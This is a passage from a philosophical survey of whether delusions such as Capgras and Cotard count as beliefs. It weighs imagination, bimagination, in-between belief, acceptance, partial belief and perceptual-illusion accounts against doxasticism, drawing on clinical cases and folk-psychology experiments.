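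Inner speech does not settle the matter either, because the words "my wife has been replaced" could run through the mind of someone who believes it or someone who imagines it. Miyazono mentions another theory, on which beliefs and imaginings feel different and delusions feel like beliefs. This theory fits Currie's account better, since an imagining without its usual feeling of control might feel like a belief. But not all patients describe their delusions this way. The Capgras patient with two families felt that he was making his story up, and if he noticed that, his self-monitoring had not failed in the way Currie's account requires.

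### Believing that one believes

On Currie's account, the husband believes that he believes an impostor has replaced his wife. López-Silva and colleagues object that this second-order belief should lead him to act as though an impostor had replaced her. Noordhof agrees, and adds that the husband should also worry about his wife and wonder whether the impostor means him harm. If he does neither, Currie faces much the same puzzle about inaction as a doxasticist.

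Currie's defenders could reply that people do not always act on what they think they believe. Suppose a therapist persuades a woman that, deep down, she believes everyone dislikes her. She believes that she has this belief, but she may still think that people like her, and accept their invitations. This shows that a second-order belief need not guide action as the corresponding ordinary belief would. But she learned about her belief from someone else, and would say "I seem to believe that people dislike me", not "people dislike me". The husband, by contrast, says outright that the woman in his house is an impostor.

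Saying that the second-order belief is unconscious would not help. Noordhof points out that nothing would then explain why patients report believing their delusions.

A similar difficulty arises when patients know that their delusion contradicts something else they believe. LU, for example, could see that her own movements counted against her being dead. On Currie's account, she was imagining that she was dead but thought she believed it, so from her point of view two of her beliefs contradicted each other. There would have been no conflict if she had known she was only imagining it. Currie would therefore have to explain why LU did not immediately give up one of the two. Noordhof argues that a doxasticist could use the same explanation, whether it is distraction or something else. If so, Currie's account has no advantage over doxasticism in the cases where the contradiction is hardest to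 understand.

### Can the patient go on merely imagining?

In *Imagination and delusion*, the philosopher Neil Levy makes a different objection, that taking oneself to believe something seems to be self-fulfilling. If a person considers whether she believes that the shop is open and sincerely concludes that she does, she thereby believes it. Levy allows for apparent exceptions, such as self-deception and perhaps unconscious prejudice. But the husband would have to be another exception, and Currie's account does not explain why he would be one.

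According to Noordhof, Currie also concedes that someone who believes that they believe a claim will probably assume it is true, and so come to believe it. Some delusions could then start as imaginings and become beliefs. The concession is sensible, but it weakens Currie's account, because a patient who has come to believe his delusion should also start to act on it. The account explains inaction only while the delusion remains an imagining, and many delusions last for years.

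Levy thinks there is evidence that ordinary people slide from imagining to believing. Some of it comes from experiments like Gilbert's. In a 1985 study by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters warned them beforehand that the feedback on their performance would be bogus, but it still affected how well they thought they had done. Noordhof doubts that they believed the feedback. They may have used it as a starting point for a guess and not adjusted far enough, as people do when they estimate the population of Chicago after hearing a number that is much too low.

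Levy's other examples involve stranger ideas. People who claim to channel spirits or aliens often seem to begin by pretending. Guides to channelling tell beginners to stop asking whether they are producing the voice themselves and to believe, for now, that they have made contact. This is close to deliberately inducing the failure Currie describes, and it apparently ends in belief. Levy also cites the psychologist Daniel Schacter's account of Paul Ingram, who at first denied his daughters' accusations of abuse. His pastor encouraged him to recover memories by imagining what might have happened. Ingram then confessed, even to crimes involving satanic sacrifices, and went to prison. Levy sees little reason to doubt that he believed his confession.

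If people who can usually keep track of their own imagining sometimes come to believe what they imagine, patients who have trouble keeping track should be even more likely to do so. These examples do not show how often this happens, and most people who daydream or play a part never come to believe the fiction. But the examples make it hard to assume that an imagining will remain one after a person loses track of its source.

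Philip Gerrans's related account might fill the gap. He thinks delusions come from the brain's default network, which produces stories and thoughts about oneself. To become a belief, such a thought has to pass a consistency check, which depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. A delusion takes up so much attention that the patient cannot carry out this check, and so neither accepts nor rejects the delusion.

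Levy objects that this makes patients more rational than other people in one respect, because other people come to believe things they have not checked. Levy also points to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which most patients know that their obsessive thoughts are unreasonable, even though the thoughts take up a lot of attention. Gerrans replies that they may lose this insight when something triggers the thoughts, as an addict may understand the addiction and still give in. Levy had seen no evidence that insight disappears at such moments, but did not claim to know the research well.

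### Patients who argue for their delusions and act on them

López-Silva and colleagues' main objection is that many patients treat their delusions as beliefs, giving reasons for them and trying to convince other people. Some also act on them in ways that fear or habit can't explain. One Capgras patient killed his stepfather and decapitated him to look for batteries in his head. The act makes sense only if he thought his stepfather really was a mechanical impostor.

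Gerrans replies that imagination guides far more behaviour than people realize. A mother whose teenager is late may phone friends, pace the house and drive around the neighbourhood. Gerrans thinks she is acting out an imagined kidnapping to relieve her anxiety, without really believing that it has happened. A simpler explanation is that she thinks there is a small chance that something terrible has happened, and even a small chance justifies a few phone calls. If she knew that her child was safe upstairs, she could still imagine a kidnapping, but she would not drive around the neighbourhood.

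Patients' distress is also hard to explain if they are only imagining. In *Delusions and Everyday Life*, Lavin and O'Brien quote a woman with Cotard delusion who said that she had no lungs, legs or tears and begged someone to kill her. "You don't believe me, no one believes me," she complained. People who imagine strange things do not usually plead with others to accept them. Lavin and O'Brien acknowledge that Currie can reply that the woman mistakes her imagining for a belief. This may explain her sincerity, but it also implies that her second-order belief strongly influences how she feels and what she asks for. That makes it more puzzling that the husband's second-order belief has so little influence on him.

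G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham proposed a broader metacognitive account in 2004. A delusion can begin as an imagining, a belief, a hunch or even an empty speech act. It becomes a delusion when the person identifies with it, holds on to it despite strong reasons to give it up, and lacks insight into its nature and the harm it does. Noordhof applies this account to a patient who says that worms are eating his bones. There is nothing wrong with imagining this repeatedly, and it need not be distressing. But if he takes it to be true, his distress and his need to tell people, whatever the consequences for him, make sense. Noordhof concludes that the account works better if the underlying state is a belief.

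### Which delusions the account fits

Currie's mechanism comes from a theory of schizophrenia. Tumulty follows Bayne and Pacherie in taking the account to cover monothematic delusions as well, which makes it more vulnerable to Bayne and Pacherie's objection that someone who cannot tell imagining from believing should mistake other imaginings for beliefs too. This may happen in schizophrenia, since a patient can have several delusions, hear voices and think that others control his movements. But a man whose only symptom after a stroke is Capgras does not mistake his daydreams for beliefs. A defender could say that the missing response to his wife's face prompts this one imagining and makes it seem to come from outside. But then the strange experience explains most of the delusion, and there is little evidence of a general failure of self-monitoring.

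The account therefore has trouble with some of the cases that made it attractive. Circumscribed delusions like his look most like imaginings, but the proposed mechanism fits them poorly. The mechanism fits schizophrenia better, but many delusions in schizophrenia are elaborated, and patients often act on them. The account may work best for patients with schizophrenia who keep their delusions apart from everyday life.

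An anti-doxasticist can accept this limit. Noordhof notes that many anti-doxasticists allow that some delusions are beliefs, and that some doxasticists, including Bayne and Pacherie, allow that some are not. It is much easier to defend the claim that imagination explains delusions in a certain group of patients than in all of them. Noordhof thinks a defender of this narrower claim has to show that the patients' inaction follows more naturally from imagining than from a belief whose effect on action is blocked, and that a person who was only imagining would still count as having a delusion.

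Recent assessments mostly go against Currie. Noordhof judges that no anti-doxastic account has yet succeeded and that the debate currently favours doxasticism. *Beliefs and imaginings* compares the two approaches and also finds it more plausible that delusions are beliefs. Lavin and O'Brien are more sympathetic to the idea that delusions resemble fantasy and magical thinking, which they find in ordinary love and grief. But they think philosophers should work out what a delusion is about before asking whether it is a belief or an imagining.

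Noordhof allows that some patients may be engaged in an imaginative project that they take very seriously. The six people in Copenhagen who described a private inner world might be examples. But if they knew that this world was their own, they were probably not deluded about it.

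## Bimagination, acceptance, partial belief and in-between states

On Currie's account, a delusion starts out as an imagining that the patient mistakes for a belief, so he had to explain why patients make this mistake. Andy Egan proposed in 2009 that a delusion can be partly like an imagining and partly like a belief. Other philosophers compare delusions to working assumptions or perceptual illusions, or deny that every patient must either believe a delusion or not believe it.

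### Egan's bimagination

Egan's "bimagination" is an attitude that plays part of the functional role of belief and part of that of imagination. As Porcher explains, Egan noticed that patients often fail to draw obvious conclusions from their delusions and fail to act on them. Beliefs are not normally this isolated, but patients also insist on their delusions, which people do not normally do with things they imagine.

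The proposal assumes that a state can play some parts of a functional role without playing the others. A state that guides action usually also responds to evidence and fits with the person's other beliefs, but perhaps it need not. There could then be a range of states, from ones that work almost exactly like beliefs to ones that work almost exactly like imaginings. A man with Capgras who lives calmly with the woman he says is an impostor would have a state somewhere in the middle, since it affects what he says as a belief would but affects what he does as an imagining would.

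This explanation is too easy to give. Suppose we divide the functional role into four parts: response to evidence, consistency with other beliefs, guidance of action, and control by the will. If each part can resemble either belief or imagination, there are 16 possible combinations. One is ordinary belief and one is ordinary imagination, which leaves 14 kinds of bimagination. If we say only that the husband has a bimagination, we have not specified which kind, so we cannot predict what he will do next. If he went to the police tomorrow, Egan could say that his state was more like a belief than it had seemed.

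Noordhof similarly objects that Egan designed bimagination to fit patients like this husband but left it unclear when a bimagining would affect a person's emotions or other beliefs. Until someone works this out, psychologists have little reason to add bimagination to their theories.

Egan could make the proposal more definite by showing that certain features of delusions regularly occur together. In the London study, for example, patients who had not acted on their delusions were also less likely to investigate or reconsider them. Egan could define bimagination as the state of a patient who sincerely asserts something but neither acts on it nor investigates it, which would at least make the proposal testable. But apathy could also make a patient less likely to act, investigate or think about an objection.

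Ordinary beliefs can also have only some of their usual effects. Noordhof borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Kind, in which someone whose partner has just died hears a noise in the next room and briefly thinks it is her. We would say that the belief in her death has not sunk in yet, not that the person only half believes it. The comparison is less helpful for a delusion that lasts months, because a bereaved person's lapses normally become rarer, whereas the husband may go on treating the "impostor" as his wife.

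It is also unclear why patients would call a bimagining a belief. Miyazono points out that if people learned about their own attitudes by watching their behaviour, patients whose behaviour was intermediate should report an intermediate state. Egan could reply that English has no everyday word for such a state, so patients choose the nearest word. But then we would expect some patients to choose "imagine" when an interviewer offers them both "believe" and "imagine".

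### In-between belief

López-Silva and colleagues put Schwitzgebel's view in the same category as Egan's because neither identifies delusions with a familiar state such as belief or imagination. But Schwitzgebel's view concerns when it is right to say that someone believes something. Unlike Egan, he does not propose a new attitude.

Porcher illustrates the underlying theory with an example from Gilbert Ryle. A skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, warn other people, skate warily, shudder, and picture possible disasters. Schwitzgebel calls this set of dispositions a stereotype. A skater who never shudders may still believe that the ice is thin, just as a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger, even though the stereotypical tiger has four. But a skater who warns everyone else and then practises her jumps in the middle of the pond matches the stereotype so poorly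 that it would be misleading to say either that she believes the ice is thin or that she doesn't.

In "Mad Belief?", Schwitzgebel argues that there is no sharp line between believing and not believing. Daiyu has none of the usual dispositions of a person who believes that most pearls are white, so she does not believe it, while a jeweller who has nearly all of them does. We can imagine a long row of people between them, each slightly more like the jeweller than the last. If there are no neighbours in the row of whom one clearly believes it and the other clearly doesn't, "believes" is a vague word, like "tall". The best way to answer whether a man of five foot eleven is tall is often to give his height. Similarly, if a patient says that the nurses are poisoning her but happily eats the food they bring, we should report both facts and not insist on a yes or no about whether she believes it.

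Many in-between cases have nothing to do with mental illness. A person may know a college friend's surname at twenty and have completely forgotten it by eighty, though the belief didn't disappear at any one moment. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, a teacher tells her class that a prime number is any positive whole number divisible only by 1 and itself. This definition wrongly includes 1. But she never lists 1 as a prime and would deny that it is one, so she seems both to believe her definition and not to believe it.

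Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, stresses that "in-between belief" describes a person who does not fit the stereotype of believing something, or of any similar attitude, very well, rather than naming a special state. If someone sings "Tea for Two" badly, we do not have to find another song they are singing well. Likewise, if the Capgras husband is bad at believing that his wife has been replaced, we do not have to find another attitude, such as imagining, that he has towards the same idea. Tumulty even doubts that he has this exact idea in mind. We may need the words "my wife has been replaced" to describe what he is disposed to say, but they may not capture a thought he fully grasps.

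Tumulty allows psychiatrists to keep saying that patients believe their delusions, as a convenient shorthand, if their listeners will not expect behaviour that the patient is unlikely to show. A psychiatrist could use the shorthand with a colleague who knows the husband, but it might mislead a police officer judging whether the woman in the husband's house is in danger.

On this view, a therapist could help the husband see that, since he lacks most of the dispositions of someone whose wife is missing, he should give up the few he has. Tumulty also suggests that therapy might help a patient acquire the dispositions he lacks, in the hope that he would then reject the belief. This seems risky in Capgras, where a more consistent believer might decide to confront the supposed impostor.

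Bayne and Pacherie had used a dispositional theory to defend doxasticism, but *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* argues that such a theory does not generally make it easier for a state to count as a belief. Whether it counts depends on which dispositions the patient has. Critics mentioned by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that delusions, like beliefs, help us explain and predict what people do on purpose. This is true of a man who moves house to escape his supposed persecutors. But Schwitzgebel holds only that some delusions are in-between cases, and such a man may fit the stereotype of a believer well enough to count as one.

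Schwitzgebel answers Bortolotti's practical worry about responsibility by saying that decisions about responsibility often should be hard, and that a theory that makes them look easy is too simple. Noordhof raises the more serious objection that saying the husband half believes in the impostor sums up his behaviour but does not explain it. If we say instead that he believes in the impostor but is too apathetic to search for his wife, we can explain why he stays at home and what might change if he recovered his drive.

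Schwitzgebel could accept that apathy explains why the husband does not search, and still deny that this settles whether he believes. Apathy may have removed some of the husband's dispositions, but he might or might not have enough left to count as believing. This reply concedes, however, that Schwitzgebel's account of belief does not itself explain the husband's failure to search.

### Delusions as acceptances

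In court, a defence lawyer may reason and act on the premise that her client is innocent while privately thinking he is guilty. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, a policy of using a claim as a premise whether or not one believes it. Frankish (2011), in *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances*, suggests that delusions may be acceptances too.

Frankish divides the mind into two levels. First-level beliefs are dispositions to behave as if something were true. They are unconscious, come in degrees, and show in what people do without reflection. Second-level attitudes are policies for conscious reasoning, which a person either has or has not adopted. A policy counts as a belief if the person adopts it to get at the truth, but only as an acceptance if they adopt it for a practical reason, as the lawyer does. Someone might accept a delusion because it meets an emotional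 need, without being aware of having done so.

This theory explains several puzzling features of delusions. A patient who has accepted a delusion for emotional reasons need not abandon it when he hears contrary evidence, just as the lawyer need not abandon her policy when she hears new evidence of her client's guilt. Patients may also fail to act on a delusion because policies depend on first-level desires. The Capgras husband has some motive for treating the woman as an impostor, but he may have a stronger desire to keep his home and stay on good terms with his family. He therefore defends the claim in conversation but does nothing that would break up the household. His unreflective habits, such as getting into bed beside her, express his first-level belief that she is his wife. Dutta similarly distinguishes explicit from implicit beliefs, but counts the delusion as a belief.

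However, patients do not seem to experience their delusions as policies they have chosen. The lawyer knows that she is playing a role, can say why, and can stop when she gets home. One of the Copenhagen patients described a delusion as a truth like the existence of gravity, which is not how people usually talk about a working assumption. Frankish answers that the patient's motives are unconscious. That is possible, but it makes a delusion much less like the lawyer's attitude, which was supposed to help us understand it.

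Noordhof asks what motive could lead someone to accept that she is dead. The idea is distressing, and the obvious reason to keep using it as a premise is that one takes it to be true. The theory also strains to explain patients who do act. On this theory, a husband who calls the police to report his wife missing does so because he is unconsciously confident that acting on his policy will have a desirable result. It is simpler to say that he thinks she is missing.

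Frankish accepts that a second-level policy can gradually produce a first-level belief. A patient who reasons from a delusion every day may eventually start to act on it without thinking. This could explain how some delusions become elaborated, but it suggests that patients would act on their delusions more as the illness progresses. Aubrey Lewis had the opposite clinical impression, though treatment or loss of motivation could hide the effect Frankish describes.

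In 2017 Richard Dub tried to explain why patients accept such unwelcome ideas. As Noordhof describes this version of Dub's account, a Capgras patient treats a feeling of unfamiliarity as evidence. The feeling produces a kind of temporary, simulated belief that lets the patient respond quickly to a possible threat without revising his other beliefs. Dub explains phobias in the same way.

A feeling seems a more plausible source for Capgras than a hidden wish, but it doesn't explain why the patient says "she is an impostor" rather than "she feels unfamiliar to me". Noordhof suspects that he says this because the feeling makes him take it to be true, in which case he believes it. The comparison with phobias also weakens the argument from inaction, because phobias strongly affect what people do. Dub holds that a patient who comes to believe the content of a delusion is no longer deluded. This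 is hard to accept, since a man who goes from merely accepting that his neighbours are spies to being convinced of it seems to have got worse.

### Partial belief

A simpler proposal is that patients who do not act on a delusion believe it only to a low degree. A degree of belief is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. People often ignore possibilities they think improbable, so a low degree of belief could explain inaction with no need for a new kind of attitude.

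Consider the patient who said that CIA agents were waiting outside to kill him, and then went out for ice cream. Let the ice cream be worth 1 unit to him, and suppose that being killed would cost him 10,000 units. If *p* is the probability, by his own estimate, that the agents will kill him before he gets his ice cream, then:

value of going out = (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10,000

Staying in is worth 0, so going out makes sense only if *p* is less than 1 in 10,001, or about 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on how much he values his life:

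| Cost of being killed, measured in ice creams | Going out makes sense only if the probability is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Most people would not risk their lives for 10,000 ice creams, so the middle row is generous to the patient. If he thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the agents would kill him, going out would make sense only if he valued his life at less than a ninth of an ice cream.

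A low degree of belief therefore explains the outing only if we deny that he was as convinced as he said. Someone who thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that agents will kill him does not normally say that they are waiting to do it. Most of the London patients also said they were absolutely or almost certain of their main delusion. If these patients had very low degrees of belief, we would need another theory to explain why they sincerely say the opposite, which is difficult, as we saw with Currie's account.

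The man may have been convinced when he spoke about the agents and much less sure when he went out. Conviction does rise and fall within a day, but to go from 80 per cent to 1 in 10,000, his odds would have to fall by a factor of about 40,000. If we treat conviction ratings as probabilities, the odds in the more successful group of the 2016 virtual-reality experiment fell by a factor of only about 4.5.

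He might also have been 90 per cent sure that the agents were outside and meant to kill him eventually, but thought the chance of their striking on this walk was less than 1 in 9,000. The walk would then make sense despite his conviction. But this explanation relies on a further belief about the agents' plans, not on a low degree of belief in the delusion, so a doxasticist can use it too.

Partial belief is better at explaining easy precautions. The man who wore a green tie as protection against the IRA gave up very little, so even a slight chance that it would save his life was reason enough to wear it. People with a low degree of belief in a serious danger should take easy precautions against it and avoid burdensome ones. The ice-cream patient doesn't fit this pattern, because he could easily have stayed indoors.

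A degree of belief is also different from an in-between belief. Porcher, following Schwitzgebel, notes that the mathematics teacher confidently states her definition in one situation and confidently contradicts it in another, which is different from being 70 per cent confident of it. The ice-cream patient may be similar. He spoke as if death were almost certain but walked out as if it were almost impossible, so an intermediate degree of belief would fit neither what he said nor what he did.

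### Delusions as perceptual illusions

Hohwy and Rajan (2011), in *Delusions as Forensically Disturbing Perceptual Inferences*, compare delusions with illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. A delusion could resist evidence for the same reason, if it comes from perceptual processes that evidence cannot correct. Illusions also tend to stay isolated from other beliefs. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the doll, but the audience does not conclude that wood can talk.

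Hohwy and Rajan also mention a Capgras patient who took his mother for an impostor when he saw her, but not when he spoke to her on the telephone. The ventriloquist illusion is similar, since listeners locate the voice correctly when there is no doll to look at. In both cases, sight may override hearing. Hohwy and Rajan acknowledge that the Capgras case is anecdotal. It also fits the simpler explanation that the patient lacked the normal bodily response to his mother's face but still responded to her voice.

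People who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion do not insist that the lines are unequal, which is a problem for comparing delusions to illusions. Hohwy and Rajan reply that many illusions go unnoticed. When we watch television, for example, voices seem to come from the actors' mouths rather than the loudspeakers. They add that illusions about emotions or one's own body are especially hard to check. Their examples include a 34-year-old man who was convinced that he stank of faeces. He washed often and chewed gum, but the smell seemed to return at once. If he really smelled it, his conviction and his precautions are easy to understand.

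Capgras is harder to explain this way. An illusion might make a woman look unfamiliar to her husband, but he cannot perceive, even mistakenly, that his real wife is somewhere else. He may also keep saying that she is elsewhere when the woman is out of the room. He has added what looks like a belief to what he perceives. Hohwy and Rajan can allow this, because they think the brain produces perceptions and beliefs by the same kind of process, in which it tries to reduce errors in its predictions. On their view, beliefs differ from perceptions mainly in tracking features of the world that change more slowly. Bortolotti therefore sees little in their theory that a doxasticist has to reject.

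They also need to explain why illusions are usually harmless. They suggest that a false perception becomes a delusion when it concerns something personal or threatening and impairs a person's ability to make decisions and take responsibility. This is a reason to treat the person, but it does little to show whether they have a belief.

Hohwy (2013), in *Delusions, illusions, and inference under uncertainty*, develops the comparison with illusions by proposing that people differ in how much uncertainty they expect, and that this affects who develops delusions. The 2026 learning study offers some support, since such expectations became less extreme as delusions eased. But these expectations could affect how people form beliefs as well as how they perceive things, so the finding does not favour the comparison over doxasticism.

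### What the proposals predict for one patient

Suppose a police officer brings the Capgras husband a missing-person form that needs only his signature. Later that day his wife telephones him from work. The table shows what we would expect under each proposal.

| Proposal | Does he sign the form? | How does he react to the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Bimagination | Either answer fits, until Egan says which effects are like those of belief | Either reaction fits |
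| In-between belief | Not predicted, though signing would make him a better match for the stereotype of believing | Not predicted |
| Acceptance | Yes, if he thinks it over and signing does not threaten something he wants more | He keeps using the premise that his wife is missing, and so doubts the caller |
| Partial belief | Yes, unless his degree of belief is tiny, because signing costs so little | He becomes somewhat less sure that his wife is missing |
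| Perceptual illusion | Probably, if he does not realize that he is under an illusion | He may recognize her voice, then doubt her again when he sees her |

If he signs at once, he may have failed to search earlier because searching took too much effort, which would fit the view of a doxasticist who blames apathy. If he refuses while still insisting that his wife is missing, a defender of partial belief has to say that he gives the idea almost no credence, and Frankish has to find a desire that signing would frustrate. Egan and Schwitzgebel could accept either result. That is more of a problem for Egan, who proposes bimagination to explain the husband's behavior, than for Schwitzgebel, who offers a way to describe the husband once we know how he behaves.

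## Is the dispute only about the word "belief"?

Two philosophers could know everything a man with Capgras will say, do and feel, and still disagree about whether he believes an impostor has replaced his wife. They might then be arguing about the word "belief" rather than about him. One way to investigate this is to study how people ordinarily use the word.

### How people describe Don

Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, ran five online experiments with people in the United States. In one, 121 people read about Don, who, after a brain injury in a car crash, tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version, Don still eats with Katherine, goes to the cinema with her and sleeps in the same bed. In the other, he refuses to do any of this. Depending on the version and the wording of the question,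 90 to 100 per cent of readers said that Don believed, or "at least on some level" thought, that Katherine was an impostor. Don's behaviour made no significant difference to their answers.

In another experiment, 202 people read about Don, who lived normally with Katherine in every version of the story but called her an impostor either once or every day. They rated statements about him from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

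| Statement | Average rating if Don says it once | Average rating if Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don believes that Katherine is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| Don thinks that Katherine is an impostor | 0.19 (not clearly different from neutral) | 1.50 |
| Don believes that Katherine is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 (not clearly different from neutral) |
| Don thinks that Katherine is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

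When Don repeated the claim, readers credited him with the belief, even though he treated Katherine the same way in both versions. On average they also agreed that he thought she was his wife, so Rose and colleagues conclude that people see him as having contradictory attitudes. But this result depends on the looser word "thinks", since readers did not agree that he believed both things.

Wording mattered even more when 137 people had to choose between belief and imagination. Ninety per cent preferred "at least on some level thinks" to "is just imagining", but only 63 per cent preferred "actually believes" to "just imagines". More than a third of the people offered the second pair chose imagination, in line with Currie's view. This fits poorly with Rose and colleagues' conclusion that people regard such delusions as stereotypical beliefs.

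Rose, Machery and colleagues gave Don's story to 5,788 people in 22 countries for *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (2017). Among those who passed a comprehension check, 91 per cent said that Don believed Katherine was an impostor when he avoided her, and 80 per cent said so when he lived with her as before. So behaviour affects people's answers a little, and the American experiment was probably too small to detect the effect. The results varied between places. When Don's behaviour did not match his words, people in Iran were divided about whether he held the belief. In Guangzhou, China, the mismatch lowered the proportion who said he did by 34 percentage points, to a level not clearly above half.

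The international team proposes that people consider sincere assertions first and ignore behaviour once they have one. They accept that a minority may not do this. Clipp (2020), in *Delusions as Hetero-Dynamic Property Clusters*, objects that the international study treats belief as all or nothing. A reader who thought Don half believed his claim had to say either that he believed it or that he did not, whereas the 202 Americans could give milder ratings. Clipp adds that neither study tested whether people would still credit Don with the belief if he ignored good evidence against it.

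These results count against philosophers who say that the everyday concept of belief requires matching behaviour. Anyone who refuses to say that Don believes his claim is using the word more strictly than most people do, and should explain why the stricter use is better. But the readers knew only a few facts about an invented man, so their answers are not evidence about what goes on in a patient's mind. The 2014 paper explicitly leaves room for research on that question and for arguments that people should use the word differently.

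Neither study included a question about what readers expected Don to do next. A reader who says Don believes Katherine is an impostor, but does not expect him to call the police, may disagree with an anti-doxasticist only about the word "belief".

### Banning the word

Clipp thinks that most philosophers in this debate agree about what delusions are like but disagree about whether to call them beliefs. Bortolotti and Currie, for example, both say that delusions resist evidence and often fail to guide action, but only Bortolotti calls them beliefs. Clipp compares this to two people who both know that sandals have open toes but disagree about whether sandals are shoes. *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology* (Porcher, 2018) uses the example of a cucumber, which is a fruit to a botanist but not to a cook.

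The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for disputes of this kind:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is no such sentence, the dispute is only about the word.

We can try this on DS, a 30-year-old man who developed Capgras after a traffic accident. DS said that his father was really someone else, "a nice guy" who looked exactly like his father. When a doctor asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS suggested that his real father might have paid the man to look after him. His father later came into the room and said he was the real father and had sent the impostor to China. DS accepted this, but the delusion returned a week later.

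Doxasticists and anti-doxasticists can agree on all of this. If we ban "belief", we also have to ban words like "conviction" and "imagining", or the same dispute will continue using those words. The table shows what several pairs of philosophers could still disagree about.

| Philosophers | Remaining disagreement about DS |
|---|---|
| Bortolotti and Schwitzgebel | Possibly none |
| Bortolotti and Currie | Whether the process that produces daydreams also produced his idea, without his noticing that he was making it up |
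| Bortolotti and Frankish | Whether an unconscious motive keeps him reasoning from the idea, so that he would stop if the motive went away |
| Bayne and Pacherie, and Tumulty | Whether he would look for his real father if nothing held him back |

Only the dispute between Bortolotti and Schwitzgebel looks verbal. They can accept the same description of DS and differ over whether to call him a believer or an in-between case. The other disagreements are about what causes DS to say what he says, or what he would do if his circumstances changed. Clipp seems wrong, at least about Currie, to say that it would be hard to find any real difference between the two sides once we ban the word "belief".

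Clipp accepts that Miyazono raises a question of fact by claiming that delusions come from malfunctioning belief mechanisms, but doubts that anyone can answer it. We can recognize a diseased heart by its shape and position, whereas we recognize a belief mainly by what it does. The mechanisms behind beliefs probably also produce imaginings. These are reasons to think that the question is difficult or badly framed, but not that it is only about a word.

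### Replacing the question

Clipp proposes describing how the features of a delusion fit together instead of choosing a label. The proposal builds on the philosopher Richard Boyd's idea that members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. No single property is essential. Beliefs seem to be like this. Suppose a woman thinks her flatmate is at home, searches the house and does not find her. She changes her mind, and so waits for the flatmate to return before trying to discuss the rent. Because her belief responds to evidence, it is also a better guide to action.

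Clipp argues that delusions are "hetero-dynamic" clusters, meaning their features do not support one another and can change quickly for no obvious reason. The Capgras patient described by Lucchelli and Spinnler once went out to search for his wife, once flirted with her supposed double, and at other times showed no sign of the delusion. Clipp compares an ordinary belief to a ball at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back after a small push. A delusion is more like a metal ball surrounded by moving magnets, which can pull it from the valley of belief to the valley of imagination or hold it somewhere in between.

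If Clipp is right, a delusion's effects on a patient's reasoning and behaviour should vary more from day to day than those of the patient's ordinary beliefs. Researchers could test this, but Clipp's own evidence comes mainly from two Capgras patients. The proposal fits poorly with people who move house several times to escape the same persecutors. DS also had a fairly obvious reason to change his mind, since his father had given him a story explaining where the impostor had gone. And a doxasticist could say that the husband believed in the impostor on the day he searched for his wife and not on the day he flirted.

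Porcher would drop the question of whether delusions are beliefs and study the processes that produce them, from brain chemistry to the patient's experience. People could still use "belief" where it is unavoidable, such as in therapy and in court. Porcher argues that delusions vary too much for a general answer. For example, a review of 260 cases of Capgras and related delusions recorded physical violence in 18 per cent of them. That rate is too high to claim that such delusions never guide action, but it does not show that they usually do.

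Even though delusions vary, we can still ask whether they are beliefs for one patient or one group at a time. Porcher's other main argument, that the answer would explain very little, is more convincing. Daniel Paul Schreber, the German judge who thought that God was turning him into a woman, wrote that everything that happened was in reference to him. If we decide that he believed this, we still don't know what caused his experiences or why he interpreted them as he did. But Porcher's advice to stop asking does not help psychiatrists and judges, who would go on using the word "belief" without knowing when it applies.

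### What people mean by "delusion"

Part of the difficulty may come from the word "delusion". If Murphy is right that people call something a delusion when they can't explain it in the ways they usually explain beliefs, delusions are awkward examples of belief almost by definition. The exceptions are delusions that are easy to understand, such as those of jealousy.

According to Porcher, Murphy thinks we should first find out how the mind works and then ask which of its breakdowns matter to us. Bortolotti asks what we should say about delusions in the meantime. She sees no better option yet than to keep the everyday notion of belief and revise it gradually.

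Wilkinson (2020) argues in *Expressivism About Delusion Attribution* that calling someone deluded expresses a negative evaluation rather than describing a fact about the person's mind. The idea comes from ethics, where expressivists hold that people who say "killing is wrong" are expressing disapproval. Wilkinson thinks this explains why delusion is hard to define and why people judge it by several standards.

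If Wilkinson is right, two psychiatrists could agree on all the facts about a jealous husband and still disagree about whether he is deluded. Applying Chalmers's test might reveal no disputed facts, but their disagreement would be about more than a word, just as a disagreement about capital punishment is about more than the word "wrong". López-Silva and colleagues mention other philosophers who say the same about crediting people with beliefs. However, a psychiatrist who diagnoses a delusion also expects, for example, that the husband will be hard to persuade. An expressivist has to explain why an evaluation would support such expectations.

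### Does anything practical depend on the label?

López-Silva and colleagues suggest that therapists could discuss the evidence with patients if delusions are beliefs, and gradually expose patients to what they fear if delusions are more like imaginings or illusions. But some beliefs hardly respond to argument, and gradual exposure can change a belief by showing people that they are safe. In the THRIVE trial, relaxation reduced conviction about as much as cognitive therapy did, and nobody could have predicted this just from knowing whether the patients' delusions were beliefs.

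The same is true of whether to reason with a patient. DS kept repeating his claim when people offered him evidence against it, but gave it up when his father played along. A therapist can learn more about how to talk to DS from these responses than from the word "belief", although playing along worked for only a week and involved deceiving him.

The label may matter more for how patients feel about their treatment. A man who says he really believes his neighbours are poisoning him may feel dismissed if a doctor tells him he is only imagining it. López-Silva and colleagues count doxasticism's fit with how patients describe their own experience as a point in its favour. But a doctor can listen to the man and take his fear seriously without deciding whether his state is a belief or an imagining.

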